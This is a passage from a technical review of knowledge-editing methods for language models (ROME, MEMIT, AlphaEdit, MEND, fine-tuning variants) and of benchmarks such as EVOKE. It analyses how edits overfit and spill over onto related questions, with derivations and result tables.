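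Protecting a key can also cause side effects, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the key (0.9, 0.44) must keep its output while (1, 0) still receives its full change. The only update that does both is about 2.3 times as large as ROME's. It also changes the output for the key (0, 1), which ROME did not affect, by about twice as much as for (1, 0) and in the opposite direction. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid such side effects. But the algebra protects only keys that lie within the directions used by the sample, so the edit can still harm answers about a subject whose key lies outside them.

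The results of Fang and colleagues agree with this. After 2,000 sequential edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, locality on CounterFact fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit was clearly better, but about a fifth of the neighbouring prompts still went wrong, even though its projection was supposed to preserve the model's old associations. One possible cause is that keys were missing from the sample. Another is that the projection does not control how the edited states affect attention and later layers.

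### Two questions about Microsoft can present the same key

A left-to-right model computes each token's state only from that token and earlier ones. The prompts "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft is based in" are identical up to the end of the name, so the state at "Microsoft" is the same for both in every layer. At that token, the edited matrix therefore receives the same key from both prompts and returns the same changed value.

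This argument is derived from the transformer's equations, not from experiments. It holds exactly for any two prompts that are identical up to the end of the subject's name. It applies to MEMIT as well as ROME, since an edit in layer 3 changes the state at "Microsoft" equally in both prompts, so layer 4 again receives the same key in both. It also applies to AlphaEdit, which takes its keys from the same place. Only the tokens after the name differ, and they can read the changed state only above the edited layer. The later layers therefore have to produce Steve Jobs after "founded by" but not after "based in".

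The relation can also come before the subject, as in "The founder of Microsoft is" and "The headquarters of Microsoft are in". The state at "Microsoft" can then carry some information about the earlier words, so the keys may differ between these prompts. ROME's formula does not use this difference because it averages the key over random openings unrelated to founders. This produces a general key for Microsoft, which will probably overlap with the key from every prompt that mentions the company.

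Published descriptions disagree about what the key encodes. Meng and colleagues say it encodes the subject, while Fang and colleagues say it encodes the subject and relation together. The second description cannot be true of a key read at "Microsoft" in "Microsoft was founded by", because the relation comes after that token. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) takes the key to represent the subject and tries applying the rank-one update to the relation instead. A key read at the end of "founded by" could depend on both the subject and the relation. But moving the edit may create other problems. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens, positions after the subject gave poor paraphrase generalisation, poor locality or both.

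Ye and colleagues conclude that in MEMIT, the same change to the subject's representation can implement either the intended rule or the any-mention rule described earlier. Their measurements suggest that edits often implement the any-mention rule, since edited models preferred the edit target to the right answer on 70 to 75% of questions about another property of the subject. This agrees with the derivation but does not test it directly. The same key explains why the change affects those questions, but not why later layers so often fail to filter it out.

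One possible reason for that failure is that the loss used to find v\* has no term for "Microsoft is based in". In ROME, the penalty on "Microsoft is a" is the only check on the subject's other properties. A vector could satisfy the loss by encoding "founder: Steve Jobs" in a form that later layers use only when the question is about founders, but also by raising the probability of "Steve Jobs" in every context.

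Text that Meng and colleagues generated after ROME edits shows that either outcome is possible. When they edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the product for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edit had changed what kind of product the model described, despite the penalty. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings, so a change at the subject's token led to a sensible answer to a different question. These are selected examples and don't show how often each outcome occurs.

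Storing the change under the subject also makes the edit one-directional. "The company that Steve Jobs founded is" does not contain the word "Microsoft", so the model does not produce Microsoft's key when reading it. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with Seattle first require separate edits. The same edit can therefore affect too many questions about Microsoft while missing questions about Steve Jobs that it should change.

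AlphaEdit's projection cannot separate the founder question from the headquarters question when they share a key. Protecting that key would block the edit itself. Any improvement must come from a better value vector, a different place to edit, or training on the other questions.

### How the learning rate affects the value vector

ROME searches for the value vector v\* with a learning rate of 0.5, which is very high. Most later methods inherited this rate, together with a clamp that scales the vector back if it becomes too long. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), for example, lists a rate of 0.5, at most 25 steps and a clamp among its MEMIT settings. Speed is a good reason to keep these settings, because every fact needs its own search and 10,000 edits to GPT-J still took about nine hours.

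The high learning rate probably produces long vectors because Adam, the optimiser ROME uses, moves each entry of the vector by roughly the learning rate on its first step. A hidden state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, so that step can move the vector a distance of 0.5 × √1600 = 20 at a rate of 0.5, compared with 0.4 at a rate of 0.01. The search may reach a low loss at either rate, but at the higher one it can end much further from the states that the later layers normally receive.

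To check where the search ends up, Ye and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B with MEMIT on 1,031 requests and compared the optimised subject states with those of the unedited model. The inherited rate made the states extremely long. The clamp shortened them, but their lengths still differed markedly from the normal range. With a rate of 0.01, the states matched the unedited model's distribution.

Ye and colleagues then compared MEMIT at the lower learning rate with MEMIT-LTI, a variant that kept the old rate but added three loss terms meant to reduce overfitting. MEMIT at the lower rate did better on every measure they used, covering efficacy and four kinds of overfitting. They conclude that an unexamined engineering setting can matter more than a carefully designed bias.

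The comparison does not fully isolate the learning rate, because the slower version also had up to 100 steps while the others had 25. Ye and colleagues used a clamp factor of 4, whereas *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* used 0.75 for GPT-J, so the effect may be smaller under a tighter clamp. Ye and colleagues also did not run MEMIT-LTI at the lower rate, so their results don't show whether its extra terms would still help. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, but anyone who reports that a new method reduces overfitting should first check how much of the gain a lower learning rate would provide.

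The result is consistent with the shared key, since a lower rate changes the value but not the key. A very long vector at "Microsoft" may dominate whatever attention copies from that position, regardless of the question. If the vector has a normal length, later layers are more likely to use it only for relevant questions. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How well tracing predicts where to edit

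ROME and MEMIT choose which layers to edit using causal tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, measured each fact's tracing effect at each layer, and applied ROME at nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the edit target's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

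Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a fact's trace at a layer was a poor guide to how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In their regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

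Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. A harder editing task might show a stronger relationship between tracing and editing success, but Hase and colleagues report that the result held for other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets. They also tried four variants of the editing problem. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to restore the true answer from a noisy version of the subject, which closely copies the tracing experiment. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

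The finding is compatible with the averages Meng and colleagues reported. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, edits at the subject's last token worked best, and generalisation to paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the average trace. Early-to-middle layers can be a good default for all facts even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit could succeed in one of them wherever the model had stored the original fact.

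Tracing placed many of GPT-J's facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and MEMIT changed the answers by editing layers between 4 and 9. If tracing located the facts correctly, the old association may still be in the weights after the edit. The new value would then work by outweighing the old association, and the old answer could return in contexts where the new signal is weaker.

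## Fine-tuning and learned editors on very small edit sets

ROME specifies in advance which weights to change and how. In fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss on the edit sentence mostly determines this, while a learned editor such as MEND learns it from a training set of other edits. Fine-tuning can therefore overfit the edit sentence, and a learned editor can also overfit its own training set.

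### What repeated steps on one sentence do

Let x be the edit prompt and y₁, …, yₘ the tokens of the edit target. Fine-tuning takes repeated small steps to reduce

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the loss for one token, given the correct tokens before it. If the model gives "Steve" a probability of 1%, that token's loss is 4.6. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01.

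The loss gets close to zero but never reaches it, so there is always a gradient. Each step raises the model's score for the correct token and lowers its score for every other token in proportion to that token's probability. This is useful while the model still prefers "Bill" to the correct token, "Steve". Once "Steve" has 99%, further steps no longer change the answer to the edit prompt, but they still change the weights, which shifts the answers to other prompts that use those weights. The gradient shrinks as the probability rises, but the optimiser Adam partly cancels this because it divides each step by the size of recent gradients. With only one sentence to train on, the loss doesn't penalise harmful changes to other answers.

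Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, tracked the loss while editing Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. The loss on rephrased questions fell as training went on. The loss on questions that required reasoning from the new fact, such as who the first lady is after a change of president, fell for the first few steps, then rose and ended well above its value before the edit.

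Stopping fine-tuning early does not eliminate overfitting. Mitchell and colleagues stopped as soon as the edit target became the model's most likely output, or after 100 steps. In one task, they edited models to produce a ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, then tested them on both the original passage and shortened versions. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, fine-tuning succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 81% for MEND. On a model with 82 million parameters, the rates were 29% and 86%. Adding a penalty for changed outputs on other text cut the damage to GPT-Neo's general predictions by almost 90%, but lowered fine-tuning's success rate to 40%.

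### Tokens of one answer overfit at different speeds

Liu and colleagues found that before an edit, only some tokens of the new answer, such as the first, had a large loss. If the edit is meant to make a model say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, for example, "Steve" is unlikely at first, but "Jobs" is easy to predict once "Steve" is in place. Training has to continue until the model learns the hard tokens, and each step also raises the probability of the easy ones.

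To measure this, they compared the log probability of each token in the edit with the log probabilities that the unedited model gave to its own preferred outputs. They counted a token as overfitted when the edited model gave it a higher log probability than the unedited model had given those outputs. When half the tokens were overfitted, the tokens' log probabilities still varied widely.

Their correction, OVERTONE, gives each token a softer target than 100%:

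target = λ · (all probability on the correct token) + (1 − λ) · (the model's current prediction, minus its least likely tokens)

If this mixture does not rank the correct token first, OVERTONE uses the ordinary target for that step. The loss for each token is max(KL(target ‖ prediction), ε), so a token stops contributing to the gradient once the prediction is within ε of the target.

If λ is 0.1, and we ignore the removal of unlikely tokens, a "Jobs" that already has a probability of 90% gets a target of 91%, so training barely changes it. If "Steve" has 1% and "Bill" has 80%, "Bill" would still be more likely in the mixture, so "Steve" gets the full target until it is within about 11 percentage points of "Bill".

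Liu and colleagues tested OVERTONE on single zsRE edits. FT-M in the table is fine-tuning restricted to one layer. Portability measures performance on questions that require reasoning from the edited fact. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA with OVERTONE | 100.0 | 94.3 | 61.2 | 87.2 |
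| Llama 2 7B, FT-M | 99.8 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 93.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, FT-M with OVERTONE | 99.8 | 96.8 | 57.1 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 96.6 | 83.9 | 55.7 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA with OVERTONE | 100.0 | 98.5 | 51.6 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.2 | 97.9 | 58.1 | 95.9 |

Plain LoRA has perfect scores on the edit prompt and its paraphrases, and very poor ones on everything else. OVERTONE repairs most of this damage but slightly lowers the paraphrase scores. FT-M had less damage and improved less. The benefit also varies by dataset. On a set of false facts from Wikidata, OVERTONE raised LoRA's locality in Llama 2 from 10.0% to 57.9%, but its portability only from 71.9% to 74.0%. For WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, portability fell slightly in both models.

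Most of the improvement seems to depend on the per-token stop. When Liu and colleagues removed it from LoRA on Llama 2, portability dropped from 61.2% to 26.6%, close to plain LoRA. This may be because the mixture alone only scales down the ordinary gradient. If the target stays fixed during a step and no unlikely tokens are removed, the gradient on a token's scores is exactly λ times the ordinary one, and the target then rises as the model's probability for the token rises. Liu and colleagues did not test the stop without the mixture, so a simpler rule that drops each token from the loss once the model has learned it might do nearly as well.

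### Training edits one after another or all together

OVERTONE addresses the problem of training for too many steps on one edit, but when there are many edits, the order of the steps also matters. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, examined existing code and found that editing researchers usually trained on one edit until the model had memorised it, then moved to the next and never went back, whereas ordinary fine-tuning cycles through the whole dataset several times. Yang and colleagues argue that this difference, rather than a weakness of fine-tuning itself, caused much of fine-tuning's poor record in model editing.

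To check, they changed only the order and still trained on one example at a time. The results for FT-M on zsRE, in percent, were:

| Model | Efficacy, one after another | Efficacy, cycling | Paraphrase, one after another | Paraphrase, cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 |

Yang and colleagues found that later edits overwrote earlier ones. They split 1,000 edits to Llama 3 into five groups and trained on them in order. At the end, the model still gave the new answer for 96% of the edits in the last group but only 51% of those in the first. When training cycled through the edits instead, all five groups ended between 97% and 99%.

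The old baselines had flaws besides order. FT-L, another common version of fine-tuning, trains only on the last token of the answer, so its scores stayed near zero in either order.

With a single edit, cycling is the same as training to convergence, so this result cannot explain why fine-tuning overfits one sentence. Cycling may still reduce that overfitting when there are many edits. On Mistral, the paraphrase score rose from 60% of the efficacy score to 84%, a larger rise than we would expect if cycling only preserved earlier edits. One possible reason is that training on several edits in the same cycle, like training on varied data, discourages the model from learning crude rules that fit one edit but conflict with others. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and they measured side effects with general benchmarks rather than questions about related facts.

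Cycling alone left those benchmark scores low. Larger batches largely fixed this but made the edits generalise somewhat less well to paraphrases. Yang and colleagues combined both changes with a careful choice of layer in a method called LocFT-BF. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, scored on freely generated answers, it reached 99.0% efficacy and 75.8% paraphrase generalisation, compared with 64.5% and 40.6% for AlphaEdit. The average benchmark score fell only from 57.3 to 57.0. The comparison favours LocFT-BF somewhat if it can revisit old edits while its rivals cannot. In practice, it would need to keep every earlier edit and train on them all again when a new one arrives, which Yang and colleagues consider a small enough burden.

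The edits remained brittle. On CounterFact, LocFT-BF scored 99.7% on the edit prompts in all three models, but only 33.2%, 39.5% and 11.8% on the generalisation prompts, which put irrelevant text before the question. On Qwen, where LocFT-BF scored 11.8%, MEMIT scored 40.9%, though far fewer of its edits worked on the edit prompts. MEMIT computes its edits with varied text before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues added similar text to LocFT-BF's training data, LocFT-BF overtook MEMIT.

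*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Fine-tuning with limits on the weight changes had nearly perfect efficacy and left general ability intact after 500 CounterFact edits (76.2 against 76.3), but it generalised poorly to paraphrases. The gap also appears in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is far larger than the models in most editing studies. LocFT-BF installed 100,000 zsRE edits in it with 99.8% efficacy but only 57.6% paraphrase generalisation.

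### How MEND turns a gradient into an edit

For one token passing through a weight matrix W, the fine-tuning gradient that MEND transforms is a column times a row:

∇L = δuᵀ

Here u is the list of numbers entering W, and δ records how the loss would respond to a change in each number coming out. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, but u and δ have only 20,000 between them, which a small network can handle. MEND maps them to two new lists, ũ and δ̃, and edits the weights in a single step:

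W̃ = W − α · δ̃ũᵀ

The step size α is also learned. For a text of several tokens, MEND transforms each token's pair separately and adds up the results.

The list ũ determines how much the edit affects other prompts. If another prompt sends the input v into the same matrix, the output changes by −α · δ̃(ũ·v), so the change is large when v overlaps with ũ and zero when the two are at right angles. Plain fine-tuning uses u itself, so the edit also changes the output for prompts whose input to the matrix resembles the edit prompt's. ROME uses C⁻¹k\*, derived from a theory of how the layer stores facts. MEND learns from examples which ũ to use.

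MEND's training rewards edits that carry over to a rephrased question x′ with answer y′ and leave a randomly chosen question x_loc alone. Its loss is

0.1 · [−log P_edited(y′ | x′)] + KL(P_original(· | x_loc) ‖ P_edited(· | x_loc))

Neither term covers questions in between, such as when Microsoft was founded or who founded Amazon, and an edited model can get these wrong. After Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to teach a small model that Andrés Manuel López Obrador was president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president.

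### Learned editors on unfamiliar edits

A learned editor can do well on edits like those in its training set and badly on others. Ye and colleagues see this approach as a way to learn an inductive bias instead of designing one, but argue that it needs many good edited models to learn from and that nobody yet knows how to produce them. MEND trains on the right answers to a few questions after each edit, not on finished models. But the same objection applies to those questions, which include none of the harder cases.

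*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND is tied to the initial weights of the model it edits. As successive edits move the model away from those weights, MEND gets worse and eventually stops working.

Learned editors have had mixed results on kinds of edits they weren't trained on. *PropMEND* (2025) extends MEND so that edits also carry over to questions that follow from the new fact. Its lead over other methods shrank when both the entities and the relations were missing from the editor's training data. *InstructEdit* (2024), a version of MEND for several tasks, adds a written instruction to each edit. On datasets left out of training, it reportedly did about as well as an editor trained for a single task.

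Trained methods that keep edits outside the weights face the same risk. *UniEdit* (2025) trained SERAC on one subject area at a time. SERAC did best on that area and close neighbours, such as biology after training on chemistry, but handled rewordings much worse than after broad training. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) tested RECIPE, which looks up stored edits and feeds them to the model. RECIPE's average score was 93.8% on zsRE, 76.6% on CounterFact and 54.7% on a third dataset, RIPE. The paper attributes this to training that was too specific to one dataset. RIPE itself is probably not the cause, because LTE, another trained method, scored 89.8% on it.

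Training can even help with unfamiliar edits. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) tested its trained method, CoT2Edit, on edits that change the sentiment a model expresses, which its training did not include. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, CoT2Edit scored 85.2% and LTE scored 72.8%, while AlphaEdit, which has no training stage, scored 53.1%. The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than whether an editor is trained, though few of these tests involve editors that change weights.

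### An early test on image classifiers

In *Edit at your own risk*, which predates most of this work on language models, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested how well edits to image models hold up when the images change. They edited two classifiers, VGG16 and a Vision Transformer, and CLIP, which matches images to text. In one edit, they taught a classifier to recognise vehicles on snow, using photographs in which software had replaced the road with a snowy texture. They generated 136 similar tasks by combining 17 things, such as mountains, with 8 styles, such as autumn colours. The edits to CLIP improved its reading of handwritten digits and house numbers and its estimates of distance in road scenes.

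Most of the classifier edits trained a layer to give the same output for the altered photograph as for the original. The researchers then tested the models on images with blur, weather effects and other corruptions, and in some cases on drawings and paintings. They calculated two penalties:

- original task: the edited model's accuracy on shifted ordinary images, minus the unedited model's accuracy on the same images
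- edited task: the edited model's accuracy on shifted images of the edited kind, minus its accuracy on clean ones

Both measures were negative for every editing method. The second is weak evidence against editing, because blur makes images harder for unedited models too, but it is more useful for comparing methods. Rewriting, a forerunner of ROME that makes a low-rank update to one layer, lost less on both measures than several broader forms of fine-tuning. But another low-rank method did badly on the edited task, so a small update was not enough by itself.

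Brown and colleagues also tried mixing the old weights W with the edited weights W′:

W_α = (1 − α)W + αW′

As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the edited task generally rose and accuracy on ordinary images fell. Plotted against each other, the two accuracies formed a curve that bulged outwards, so an intermediate α could keep much of the edit with a modest loss elsewhere. This worked even when the edit had changed only one layer, a method called 1-layer interpolation. Editing some single layers of CLIP preserved more accuracy on corrupted images than fine-tuning the whole model, while editing others preserved less. For the distance task, the advantage held at every α measured, but for digits and house numbers it held only near α = 1.

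For these edits, the researchers could use held-out images of the edited kind to choose when to stop training, an advantage that most factual edits lack. They did not test language models. The later layer study by Yang and colleagues had similar results, although it measured general ability rather than robustness to shifted inputs. They fine-tuned Llama 3 at 160 different locations, and efficacy was almost perfect at nearly all of them. Changing a single matrix preserved general ability better than changing a whole layer, but the larger changes generalized better to paraphrases.

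## Wrong use of the new answer on related questions

An edited model often answers related questions with the edit target, even when the right answer is different. ROME and MEMIT mostly cause this error on questions about the edited subject, which produce the same or a similar key at the edited layer. Fine-tuning and MEND also cause it on questions that ask the same thing about other subjects. Much of the evidence comes from EVOKE, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built to measure editing overfit.

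### What EVOKE asks

EVOKE contains 1,489 edit requests, all for false facts. One of them moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The benchmark uses six kinds of test:

| Test | Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia | 1,489 |
| Paraphrase | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia | 2,062 |
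| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician | 458 |
| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |
| Prefix distraction | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London | 10,310 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | A question about which food Spike Hughes's home city is famous for | cheesesteaks | 822 |

The first two tests check whether the edit worked. The other four, the overfit tests, use prompts that involve the edit's subject or relation but never have the edit target as the right answer. Relation specificity corresponds to CounterFact's locality test and uses its data. Subject specificity adds questions about the edited subject, which CounterFact lacks. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question is harder to interpret, because the model also has to combine two facts.

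The counts in the table suggest that EVOKE combines two separate sets of edits. If 1,031 requests came from CounterFact, with two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts each, they would give exactly the 2,062 and 10,310 listed. The remaining 458 requests would then come from RippleEdits, the dataset behind the subject-specificity test, with one question each. If so, a method's same-subject and same-relation scores would come from different edits, which could explain part of any gap between them. Comparing two methods on the same test avoids this problem. With only 458 questions, the same-subject scores also have a margin of error of up to about five percentage points.

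### How the overfit score works

For each question, Zhang and colleagues record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, to the edit target and to the answer that was correct before the edit. For efficacy and paraphrases, they report how often the new answer is more probable than the old one. For the overfit tests, the main measure is the Editing Overfit Score:

EOS = share of questions for which P(correct answer) > P(edit target)

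A higher score therefore means less overfitting, despite the name. The paper's text describes the opposite quantity, the share of cases in which the model favours the edit target. The formula must be correct rather than the text, because unedited models score highly and the results tables mark higher scores as better.

The score compares only two answers. A model passes if it prefers "musician" to "Philadelphia" as Spike Hughes's profession, even if it would write "footballer". It can also fail when it gives both answers a tiny probability. This could well happen with GPT-J, which gave the correct answer to same-subject questions an average probability of only 7% before any edit. It therefore helps to check the probability of the edit target as well.

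### Same-subject and same-relation questions

The table gives the overfit and paraphrase scores for two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model and method | Paraphrase | Same subject | Same relation | Same relation, after the edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.47 | 80.35 | 84.28 | 64.81 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 97.73 | 61.5 (doubtful) | 9.74 | 4.58 |
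| GPT-J, fine-tuning with capped changes | 45.44 | 77.07 | 80.24 | 56.30 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 54.17 | 33.84 | 53.09 | 29.40 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.27 | 6.77 | 79.64 | 32.57 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95.23 | 17.69 | 82.14 | 39.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, no edit | 15.08 | 97.38 | 82.92 | 58.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 92.48 | 46.07 | 18.83 | 5.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning with capped changes | 21.53 | 95.20 | 81.08 | 53.17 |
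| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 93.60 | 45.63 | 81.11 | 46.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 96.80 | 23.36 | 78.08 | 25.36 |

ROME and MEMIT hardly changed the same-relation scores but sharply lowered the same-subject scores. After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit target on only 6.77% of same-subject questions. The edit target's average probability on these questions rose from 0.63% to 54.15%. In Llama 2, the edits also suppressed knowledge that the model had shown before, lowering the average probability of the correct answer from 42.37% to 15.23% with ROME and to 8.93% with MEMIT.

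Of the four rules described earlier, ROME and MEMIT tend towards the any-mention rule, while fine-tuning tends towards both the any-mention rule and the any-founder rule. On same-relation questions, fine-tuning raised the average probability GPT-J gave the edit target from 0.31% to 56.46%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and MEND affect both kinds of question because they map the whole prompt to the edit target, whereas ROME and MEMIT work through the representation of the subject.

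All the methods were tested on the same 10,310 same-relation questions, so different sets of edits cannot explain this contrast. On those questions, ROME scored 79.64% in GPT-J and fine-tuning scored 9.74%. On the same-subject questions in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning scored higher, with 51.31% to ROME's 21.83%.

Fine-tuning's same-subject result on GPT-J is probably a misprint. The paper lists an average probability of 37.5% for the edit target, 0.38% for the correct answer, and a score of 61.5%. The correct answer would therefore have beaten the edit target on most questions while being about a hundred times less probable on average. The first and last figures look swapped, but switching them back doesn't fully fix the row. Every other same-subject score in the table corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 458, but neither 61.5% nor 37.5% does. The nearest possible scores are 61.4% and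 61.6% (281 and 282 questions), and 37.3% and 37.6% (171 and 172 questions). The results for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 are a better guide to how fine-tuning affects same-subject questions.

Fine-tuning with capped changes appears almost harmless in the table mainly because it taught the model so little. It scored above 99% on GPT-J's edit prompts but only 45% on their paraphrases, which is close to the exact-question rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore give little weight to its overfit scores, or to those of MEND, which had a similar paraphrase score. But MEND did far more damage than capped fine-tuning for about the same amount of generalisation, so an edit that generalises weakly can still do harm.

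### Repeating the edited fact before another question

The last column of the table shows what happens when the tester puts the edited fact before a question about the same relation but a different subject. The added sentence doesn't change the right answer, so Max Mosley still comes from London even if Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues used this kind of test earlier in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023), and Zhang and colleagues credit them for it.

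The unedited GPT-J's score fell from 84.28% to 64.81% when the sentence came first, perhaps because a word is more likely to be predicted if it has just appeared in the text. The score fell much further after an edit, from 79.64% to 32.57% with ROME and from 82.14% to 39.32% with MEMIT. Testing only ordinary same-relation questions would have made these edits look almost harmless to other subjects.

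This probably happens because the sentence puts the subject's name in the prompt, which brings in the changed value, and later layers can use that value even though the question is about Max Mosley. But the sentence also contains the word "Philadelphia" and repeats the edit prompt exactly, so the test cannot separate these effects. Testing a prefix such as "Spike Hughes was a musician" would show whether the name alone is enough.

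Something similar could easily happen in ordinary use. A document might mention an edited fact in one paragraph and include a question about a different person in the next, and the edited model would be more likely than the original to confuse the two people.

### The same tests on newer models

Ye and colleagues reran EVOKE in 2026 on four chat models, making one edit at a time. They reported the share of questions on which the edit target was more probable than the correct answer. This is the reverse of the original score, so lower is better in the next table. All figures are percentages.

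| Model and method | Same subject | Same relation | Same relation, after the edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no edit | 2.18 | 10.44 | 30.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 88.21 | 92.22 | 95.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEND | 25.98 | 60.12 | 80.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ROME | 57.42 | 15.50 | 45.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 72.93 | 18.28 | 72.25 |
| Mistral 7B, no edit | 2.40 | 16.16 | 29.94 |
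| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 99.78 | 98.40 | 97.61 |
| Mistral 7B, MEND | 24.02 | 50.03 | 67.13 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 50.87 | 19.39 | 37.04 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 70.31 | 21.15 | 52.67 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, no edit | 6.33 | 13.79 | 35.70 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, fine-tuning | 91.70 | 93.11 | 97.25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, MEND | 51.31 | 84.36 | 91.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ROME | 67.25 | 18.35 | 42.95 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, MEMIT | 75.33 | 18.60 | 45.70 |

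The unedited models preferred the edit target on 2 to 6% of same-subject questions, and MEMIT raised this to 70 to 75%. On same-relation questions, the rate was 10 to 16% before the edit and 18 to 21% after. Ye and colleagues describe the same-relation result as virtually no overfitting. That is a little generous, since MEMIT added 5 to 8 percentage points, but the increase is much smaller than on same-subject questions.

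More capable models were not clearly less prone to this error. Qwen3.5 9B was the strongest of the four models but had a higher same-subject rate after MEMIT than Llama 3.1 or Mistral, although the differences are close to the margin of error. Qwen1.5, with half a billion parameters, did worse than the other three, at 89.08% with MEMIT and 96.29% with ROME.

ROME did less damage than MEMIT to answers about the same subject in all the models with at least 7 billion parameters, from Llama 2 onwards. It did more damage than MEMIT in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and the smallest Qwen. The settings, such as the clamp and learning rate discussed earlier, may matter as much as the methods.

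The figures for fine-tuning also reflect the severe damage this version of it did to some models. When Ye and colleagues asked multi-hop questions in a normal chat, a judge model rated the fluency of the fine-tuned Mistral's replies at 21.4 out of 100, against 98.6 for the original model. A model in that state would fail almost any test. Neither EVOKE study included OVERTONE or LocFT-BF, the improved versions described above, so the results do not show how well fine-tuning could do.

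MEND affected same-subject questions more than same-relation ones in GPT-J, but affected same-relation questions more in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5.

Putting the edited fact first did less additional harm in the newer models when the edit came from ROME. With that sentence first, the unedited models already preferred the edit target about a third of the time, and ROME raised the rate by only 7 to 14 percentage points. MEMIT raised it by anywhere from 10 points in Qwen3.5 to 41 points in Llama 3.1.

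All these scores compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Ye and colleagues argue that such comparisons poorly predict how a chat model behaves in use, where it can write a full reply and work through the question. They tested this only on multi-hop questions, so it is unclear how often an edited Qwen3.5 would tell a user that Spike Hughes's profession was Philadelphia. The model might avoid that answer by working out that a city is not a profession, or by beginning its reply with words that lead to the right answer.

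One of their chat examples suggests that an edit can still change other facts about a subject in subtler ways. After MEMIT changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a play by Federico García Lorca, from Spanish to Tamil, Qwen3.5 called it a "Tamil epic poem", although the edit was meant to change only the language. EVOKE's overfit score would miss this error because it measures only whether the model prefers the edit target, and "epic poem" is neither the edit target nor the right answer.

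### Edits as adversarial attacks

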